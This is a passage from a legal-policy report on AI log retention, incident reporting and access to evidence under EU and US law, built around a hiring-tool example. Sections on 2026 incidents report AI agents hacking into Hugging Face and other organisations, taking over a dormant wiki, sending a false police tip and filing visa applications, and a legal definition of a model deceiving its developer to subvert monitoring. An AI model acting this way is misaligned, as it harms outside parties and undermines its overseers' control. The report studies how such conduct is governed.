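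Schnurr describes other difficulties. A vendor that buys a model through a cloud company has a contract with the cloud company but possibly none with the model's maker. If the vendor's tool searches the web, a website's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using the site, and is unlikely to sign an agreement. Free access doesn't exempt the website, because the exemption is for free and open-source licences. The exemption also excludes general-purpose models, so the maker of an open-weight model still needs an agreement.

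Schnurr also worries that suppliers may stop serving high-risk uses if the demands on them are unclear or excessive. The concern is reasonable, though the project behind the paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties.

The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, Schnurr still treated such terms as a possibility. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the EU's template for public buyers as non-binding, and that template isn't meant for vendors that buy access to models. Private templates also exist. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from the technology lawyers' society SCL, includes a clause on third parties that supply providers.

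Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave provider and deployer duties to later documents. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on those duties and on responsibilities along the value chain. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These articles include the deployer's duty to keep logs but not Article 19, even though both provisions use the phrase "under their control".

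### Six months and the limits on storing personal data

Nearly every entry in a hiring tool's log is about a person. The GDPR allows a company to process only the personal data it needs (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as it needs it (storage limitation). The AI Act leaves these rules in place. Both of its articles on log retention set a minimum of six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law.

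The GDPR doesn't give a number of months, so it is debatable whether its general limit on storage "provides otherwise". It is more plausible that the AI Act's duty is itself a reason to keep the log, and that data minimisation limits what goes into it. An employer's privacy officer might argue that a rejected applicant's CV is no longer needed once someone else has taken the job, but accepting that argument would cancel the six-month minimum in most hiring cases.

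For example, the vendor could log the application number, the prompt version, the retrieved passages and the score, and leave the CV in the employer's recruitment database, so that there is only one copy of it. But the record would then depend on both companies' deletion schedules. If the employer deleted the CV in the third month, the vendor could no longer rebuild the prompt or test the tool with a different graduation year.

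The two laws also give the vendor different roles. Under the GDPR, the vendor is the employer's processor and follows its instructions, but the AI Act gives the vendor its own duty to keep logs. If the employer tells the vendor to delete everything after 60 days, the vendor can't simply obey. The GDPR lets a processor keep data after a contract ends if EU law requires it. This suggests that the vendor should keep the log, but it might then become a controller for that storage. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, have planned joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together.

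The new Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when that is strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. A vendor that found and fixed a bias against one ethnic group would have to delete the data behind its finding, although it could keep a report that didn't identify anyone.

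The main argument against a longer period is that a breach would expose more people. If the vendor scores 100,000 applications a year and logs each CV, it holds about 8,200 of them under a 30-day rule and about 50,000 under a six-month rule. The extra storage costs very little, but a hacker could steal six times as many CVs. Keeping records can also do harm in other ways. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping has consequences of its own, good and bad, which organisations may have to manage. For instance, an employer could use a log of everything a recruiter clicks to monitor the recruiter.

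The argument for a longer period is that some harms take a long time to come to light. The candidate complained on day 45, but many rejected applicants suspect a problem only when they hear about others like them. French law gives people five years to sue over discrimination at work, counted from when it comes to light, so the logs could be deleted long before that period ends. Finding a pattern may also require more than six months of decisions, particularly at an employer that recruits once a year.

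Keeping logs for six months seems defensible for people who complain early, provided that a complaint stops the deletion, but the Act has no general rule requiring this. Only a longer period helps people who learn of the harm after that.

### California's four-year rule

California requires employers to keep records for much longer. Under state Civil Rights Council regulations in force since 1 October 2025, they must keep data from automated-decision systems for four years after making the record or taking the employment decision, whichever is later. This includes the data applicants supplied, the system's results, and any data used to customise the system for a particular employer. If the candidate had applied in California in spring 2028, the employer would have to keep its record of the score until spring 2032.

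California's rule requires records to be kept for longer than the EU's does, but it doesn't require a hiring tool to generate logs. It covers records that an employer makes or keeps, so an employer that received only a score and a comment may have little else to preserve. The regulations also treat an agent that carries out hiring functions for an employer as an employer, which could extend the duty to the vendor. A model provider that sells general API access is much further from the hiring decision, so probably no rule in California would require it to keep the text either.

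## Who must report an incident, and with what evidence

The EU AI Act relies mainly on incident reports, not stored records, to alert regulators to harmful decisions. The duty to report covers serious incidents, meaning harm above a legal threshold. In the hiring example, the vendor must report because it is the provider of a high-risk system, although the employer will probably hear about the harm first. As before, the vendor launches its tool in January 2028 and the candidate applies that spring.

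### When a rejection becomes a serious incident

Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in hiring would come under the last category, the only one that does not require a death or a "serious" effect, so on a plain reading a single discriminatory rejection could count.

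The Commission reads it more narrowly in its draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting article. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, companies would have to report only serious violations that affect many people. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The vendor probably wouldn't have to report one candidate's rejection, but it would have to report that the tool marked down older applicants as a group. Freshfields gives the draft's figure for serious property damage (more than 5 percent of the purchase price), but no figure for how many rejected applicants would make a report mandatory. According to DLA Piper (2025), many companies have complained that the Act's own terms are vague too.

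This makes the pattern more important than the individual decision, but the employer may not be able to see the pattern. An employer that filled one post has a few dozen scores to compare, whereas the vendor has scores from all its customers, if it kept them.

The draft is broader on causation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that an indirect link between the AI system and the harm would be enough, for example when a bank refuses a loan after a flawed AI assessment. The vendor therefore couldn't avoid reporting just because a recruiter clicked "reject".

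### From the employer to the authority

Suppose 30 rejected applicants over 50 compare their results and complain together on day 45. If the employer concludes that this is a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises such products. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

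The vendor must then report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the vendor establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". Freshfields describes a widespread infringement as a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states at once. A vendor that sells the same biased tool to employers in three countries might therefore have two days instead of 15. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

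It is unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 73*, the period runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's knowledge most naturally counts when the deployer itself has to report. If it also started the vendor's reporting period, an employer that ignored the complaint for two weeks would use up nearly all of the vendor's time.

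An employer takes over the vendor's duties if it can't reach the vendor. Under the draft, the vendor counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, so a complaint that arrives on a Friday evening could make the employer responsible by Sunday. The employer would then have to report on a system whose prompt and model version it may never have seen.

The table shows how these deadlines would apply if each company used all the time it had and the vendor's time ran from when the vendor heard from the employer.

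| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | The model provider has normally deleted its log by now |
| 45 | The applicants complain and the employer identifies a serious incident |
| 46 | The employer informs the vendor and the authority |
| 61 | The vendor's report is due |
| 68 | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| 98 | The AI Office must have answered, if the authority asked it for help on day 68 |

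As a last step, an authority that can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the provider's general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The vendor has no comparable power, so the authority's request could be valuable for learning how the provider had changed the model, though it wouldn't recover the deleted text of the candidate's exchange.

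Article 73 doesn't list the evidence a report must contain or require the vendor to attach the decision record. The Commission has drafted a reporting template, which Latham & Watkins calls extensive. After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the draft, companies are expected to answer an authority's questions within 24 hours, which would be hard for a vendor that first has to work out which endpoint and model scored the applicants.

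Before informing the authorities, the vendor must also not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples include replacing a component involved in the incident, overwriting datasets, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. An engineer might first want to add "ignore the applicant's age" to the system prompt, but that could destroy the evidence. The vendor can make that change once it has told the authority, because Article 73 doesn't require permission. It can run the tool on CVs with changed graduation years straight away, since that doesn't alter the system.

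This rule binds the vendor but not the model provider, which may retire the snapshot or change its serving software in the meantime. It also covers only what a company does while investigating and doesn't impose a general duty to preserve evidence, so logs already due to expire could still be deleted.

The reporting rules differ for a few companies. If the same company made the model and the hiring tool, it would usually report to the AI Office, which would pass the information on to a national authority. Firms that already report incidents under an equivalent EU law use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. A bank would therefore report a failure of its loan-scoring tool under financial law, but would report discrimination by the tool under the AI Act.

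### When the duty takes effect

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and that year's amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. The amendment also postponed the deployer's duty in Article 26(5). Article 73 will therefore affect hiring tools only from December 2027, when the logging duties also start, and the same exemption for older tools applies.

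The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a consultation draft on 26 September and gave companies until 7 November to comment (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026, so the 24-hour deadlines and the "many people" threshold could still change.

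### What the makers of the most capable models must report

A separate duty already applies to makers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the voluntary Code of Practice for these models sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

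*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Several American states have since passed such laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to developers of frontier models, which require very large amounts of computing power to train.

California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts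 only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Serious incident, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
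| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

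New York's deadline is shorter than the EU's 15 days, but it applies to far fewer events. If a hiring tool rejected thousands of older applicants, that would be a serious incident in the EU but almost certainly not a critical safety incident in either state. Neither state's law requires the vendor or the employer to report incidents unless it develops frontier models itself. A state report also contains little that would help an investigator. Arnold and Llerena describe the required contents as little more than the date and a short summary.

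### Who can establish the cause

A report under Article 73 depends on a link between the system and the harm, and the evidence for that link is split among different companies. The employer knows whom it rejected and hears the complaints, but it can't examine the model. The model provider processed every CV, but that traffic doesn't show whether a recruiter rejected anyone. The vendor has the scores and prompts, but often doesn't know whom its customers hired.

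Article 73 partly allows for this by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The vendor doesn't need to explain an individual score. If the test with changed graduation years shows a clear gap in average scores, that should be enough for a report.

A company could still delay reporting by not running the test. The 15 days start when it becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. The vendor could argue that it had received 30 complaints but wasn't aware of any incident until it checked the scores. An authority would probably reject this argument if the vendor had made no effort to find out, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

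Causes that affect several companies are harder to find. Suppose a model provider releases a snapshot that scores older applicants three points lower, and 40 vendors switch to it in the same month. Each vendor might dismiss the change as noise. The model provider is the only company connected to all 40, but it doesn't see the rejections, and Article 73 doesn't require the vendors to report them to the provider. The provider's own duty under Article 55 wouldn't apply if the snapshot were a cheaper model without systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* similarly criticizes the draft guidance for assuming a simple one-to-one link between a system and a harm and missing effects that build up across several systems.

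The vendor would have to rely on its Article 25 agreement to get the model provider's help, because the standard contracts cover help only with security breaches.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The first well-documented AI incident reports in Europe came from a model provider's own testing and internal use, not from a customer's deployment. They show how the rules for model providers work but are a poor guide to how a hiring vendor would behave.

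On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had done this during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and OpenAI knew which models were involved, so the public needed statements from both companies to learn what had happened.

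OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident, though Article 55, the obvious legal basis for doing so, may not have applied. The Next Web points out that the article's duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Act also excludes testing before release, except "testing in real world conditions". Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

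The incident fell below California's reporting threshold, according to state officials cited in GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena had considered this likely in July. They thought the agents had arguably used deception in an evaluation that was arguably not designed to elicit it, but that the hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. Their main complaint is that an authority often can't judge whether these conditions are met without the information a report is supposed to provide.

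According to press reports, OpenAI formally reported only one of two other incidents. In the first, its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and made about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". The second was a security incident involving RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about it but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law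 isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Act's reach is now a practical question for the Commission. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

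OpenAI's reports to the AI Office aren't public, and its public account of the Hugging Face incident left out much of what an investigator would want. Arnold and Llerena ask what prompts and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Most of the answers would be in OpenAI's records. The state laws don't require developers to hand over those records, and GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation.

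### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during the company's own testing or internal use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. In another episode, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August.

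Anthropic was both the model provider and the deployer, so it didn't have to ask another company for the main records of what its model had done. It still took about two months to notice the incident. A log is little use until a person or a monitoring system looks for the right thing in it, and a company running many tests may produce far more text than anyone can read.

None of the deadlines in the table would have made Anthropic notice sooner. Those with a fixed number of days generally start when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, not when the incident happens. A company that detects a problem after two months and reports it the next day is on time, whereas closer monitoring would have made its report due earlier. The tip probably fell below every threshold in the table.

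The delay would have mattered more in a customer's deployment. If a customer's software had sent the tip in July under Anthropic's standard terms, Anthropic would normally have deleted the text by the end of August. By late September, only the customer's own log could have shown what the model had done.

Within days, the US government's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published guidance for incidents during training and evaluation. Hoefer explains that the guidance applies when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It is also more specific about evidence than Article 73 or the state laws. Under it, developers should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for the root cause. But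 the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't cover a hiring tool that follows its instructions and treats older applicants unfairly.

### Whether more incidents should be reportable

GovAI wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify whose agent was involved, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Arnold and Llerena would likewise lower the threshold for reporting, because a short report takes little effort, and would let authorities demand details afterwards.

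These proposals are mainly about frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, partly because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens after someone downloads it. They would define risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the context in which people use it, rather than by the computing power used in training. That definition seems to fit the hiring example better, because the context causes most of the risk there and the model may be cheap.

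There are good reasons not to make everything reportable. Writing a report in the first hours of an incident can take people away from stopping the harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and details once the incident is over. Reports can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, so authorities would have to protect them. Authorities also need enough staff to read them. The EU unit that enforces the rules for the most capable models had 36 people when its new powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web.

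Wider reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If vendors had to report every test that found bias, the vendor that tested most would file the most reports and look the worst. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements, so that companies can't avoid reports by skipping tests, and would let companies submit some results in anonymous, combined form. Anonymous reporting could work for near misses, but an authority investigating the rejection of 30 applicants needs to know which vendor was involved.

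Of these proposals, a duty to preserve data would probably help someone in the candidate's position most, but it would have to start early. Suppose the applicants complained on day 20 and the employer informed the vendor on day 21. If the vendor had to pass the request IDs to the model provider immediately, the provider would still have about nine days to save the text. If the duty started only with the vendor's formal report, which could arrive as late as day 36, the provider would normally have deleted the text by then.

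The hardest objection is that companies may not report candidly. As Hoefer points out, a report that explains what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Commission has made clear that reporting an incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in the report may still be damaging. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. This might produce better reports, but if the protection kept a report out of court, the rejected applicants could lose the clearest account of what the tool had done to them.

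## How injured people and courts obtain the records

A rejected candidate can seek information about the decision without waiting for a company to report an incident and without having a contract with the vendor or the model provider. In Europe, the candidate can demand an explanation under data protection law. In the United States, a lawsuit lets each side demand documents from the other. Both routes are limited to records that still exist, and legal disputes usually last far longer than 30 days.

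### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives people extra rights when a decision that significantly affects them is "based solely on automated processing", including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies could try to avoid the resulting duties by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

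A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

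An employer that buys a screening tool is in much the same position as that lender. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, reads the judgment as extending the rules to service providers that generate scores. The candidate would still have to show that the employer draws strongly on the tool. Records showing that recruiters rejected 98 of the 100 people on the "not recommended" list would be good evidence of this, whereas a log showing that they opened each CV and overruled the tool a quarter of the time would give the employer a good answer.

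OQ could ask SCHUFA directly because SCHUFA was a controller, but the vendor in the hiring example is normally the employer's processor, so the candidate has to ask the employer. The employer can require the vendor to help answer the request, because the GDPR obliges processors to assist. If the vendor also uses applications for its own purposes, such as improving its scoring for all customers, it may be a controller too, and the candidate could ask it directly. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't clearly extend to the model provider, which generated the text of the score but didn't choose the criteria or the cut-off.

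### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what companies have to disclose. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

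An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The case reached the CJEU, which gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after CK won in Austria.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The CJEU held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because people can't readily understand either. However complex the process, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. For a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data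 would have changed the result.

That last option suits language models, which have no simple formula to disclose. It resembles the test in which the vendor changes the graduation year on a CV and scores it again. But because the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied", the vendor would need the system prompt from day 1. The judgment doesn't list the records a company must keep.

The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with this requirement. The employer therefore couldn't refuse simply because the vendor considers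 its system prompt confidential, although the candidate might receive only a summary of it.

A complaint to a data protection authority may be the candidate's best way to reach the model provider. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can demand personal data and other necessary information from processors as well as controllers, so its access doesn't depend on the employer's or the vendor's contract. The authority must act quickly, though. An employer normally has a month to answer a request, so a candidate who asks on day 45 and waits for the answer will complain around day 75. OQ complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, which rejected her complaint in June 2020.

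### The employer's duty to explain under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

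Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter click "reject". However, the explanation may contain little detail. The employer could describe the tool's role by saying that it gave the candidate 41 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that the recruiter followed the recommendation, without showing why the score was 41.

Article 86 also places the duty on the employer, the company with the fewest records. It doesn't require the vendor or the model provider to supply what the employer lacks, so the employer needs a contract that does. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which leaves the GDPR as the main route for fully automated decisions. Article 86 probably has no practical effect on hiring tools until December 2027, for the same reason as the incident-reporting duty in Article 73.

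### Discrimination claims in European courts

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the candidate can sue for discrimination. EU equality law makes this somewhat easier, because once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a court could count the employer's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

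*Meister* would help a candidate whose employer has the score and won't disclose it. It is less clear what a court should do if the employer answers truthfully that the vendor's log has expired. The candidate could argue that an employer shouldn't buy a tool whose decisions it can't document, while the employer could reply that it hasn't withheld anything.

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive the idea. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That argument is weaker on evidence, because the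 Act gives regulators access to a vendor's logs but gives the person affected only a right to an explanation, under Article 86.

### Claims over defective AI products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more to help claimants get evidence, but it won't help most rejected candidates. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or private data, but discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves.

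A candidate who developed medically recognised depression after the rejection might have a claim, since the directive covers psychological injury. But they would have to show that the screening tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and an unfair score isn't naturally described as a lack of safety.

The directive better fits a case in which a health app that uses a model through an API tells a patient to take twice the correct dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. The app's vendor is the manufacturer of the product, and the model provider is probably the manufacturer of a component. If the model was defective and made the app defective, the patient can claim the full damages from either company.

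EU countries have to apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national progress, explains that a correction settled a one-day ambiguity in the directive, which covers products placed on the market after 8 December. In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting national laws. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

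The delay matters because the patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not create a new duty to disclose evidence. Apps already on the market also stay under the 1985 rules, unless a substantial modification makes them new products. A software update can count as one, and a switch to a different model might too.

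To get evidence under the new rules, the patient has to sue and present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. A vendor therefore might not satisfy the court by handing over a million lines of raw log. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that these duties go beyond its existing rules on producing documents.

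The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive lets the court presume some of this. The court presumes that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The directive's preamble applies the presumption about safety rules to products that lack a logging function required by law. Once the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act starts, the presumption could cover a high-risk system that can't log events as the article requires.

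If a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, the patient only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. One example in the preamble is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

### When another company had the missing log

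The directive was written with supply chains in mind, but it doesn't specify how the presumptions work when the defendant is not the company that holds the log. The table shows the most natural reading for the health app.

| What happened to the evidence | Effect on the vendor | Effect on the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has the log but withholds it | The court presumes the app was defective | Probably none, since it withheld nothing |
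| The patient sues both companies, and the model provider withholds its log | Liable for the model's defect if that made the app defective | The court probably presumes the model was defective |
| The patient sues only the vendor, and the model provider has the log | No presumption from the missing log, unless the vendor could have obtained it | None; national law determines whether the court can order it to disclose |
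| The model provider deleted the log on schedule before anyone complained | No presumption for withholding, but the patient can argue excessive difficulty | The same, if the patient sues it too |
| The app lacks a logging function required by law | The court presumes the app was defective | Probably none, because the logging duty is the vendor's |

Scheduled deletion is probably the most common of these situations. The directive doesn't impose a general duty to keep evidence, so a model provider that deleted the text after 30 days has nothing left to disclose. If the patient succeeds by arguing excessive difficulty, the vendor is likely to pay, because it is liable both for its app and for defective components it chose to build in. Without the model provider's log, the vendor also lacks evidence it might have used to rebut the presumption.

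This is reasonable from the point of view of the patient, who didn't choose the model provider and can't see its contract with the vendor. It is harder on a small vendor, which can try to recover the money from the provider under national law but may not be able to prove that the model was defective. The presumptions protect injured people, so the vendor probably can't use them in its own claim. A contractual liability cap might also reduce what the vendor recovers, since the directive forbids such limits only against the injured person.

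The model provider has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the vendor's instructions, so both companies would want to know what the prompt contained. If the vendor's log shows that the prompt had the correct dose, the vendor can argue that the model introduced the error. Vendors therefore have a good financial reason to keep logs. Model providers have less reason to, because the vendor often has the prompt and is easier to sue.

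The patient also has much longer to sue than the AI Act requires logs to be kept. The Act's minimum is six months, while the patient has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and in most cases up to ten years after the product reached the market.

### The US order that stopped OpenAI from deleting logs

In US federal courts, a party can demand relevant documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control" through a process called discovery. It can also subpoena a company that isn't part of the case. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant evidence, a duty called a legal hold. If it then loses electronic evidence through carelessness, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can impose the most severe sanctions, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to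 the company, only if it finds that the company intended to keep that evidence from the other side. Routine deletion before anyone complained would rarely meet that standard.

*The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles, and wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang imposed a legal hold, ordering OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. A district judge upheld the order in June.

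The order covered ChatGPT's consumer plans and ordinary API customers. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and it didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had none of their text stored. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved for the case.

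If the screening tool had scored the candidate through OpenAI's API on 1 July 2025, under the default terms, OpenAI would still have had the text on day 45 because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles. To get it, the candidate would have needed their own case and a subpoena, and OpenAI could have argued that the vendor was a more convenient source.

OpenAI objected that the order sacrificed the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. That loss of privacy is serious. The news organisations couldn't know in advance which chats mattered, but in a dispute over one decision, a court could limit its order to a single request ID.

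The same litigation shows that even when logs are preserved, litigants still have to obtain the relevant ones. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A sample like this can show how often a model reproduces articles, but it would be almost useless for finding one candidate's CV.

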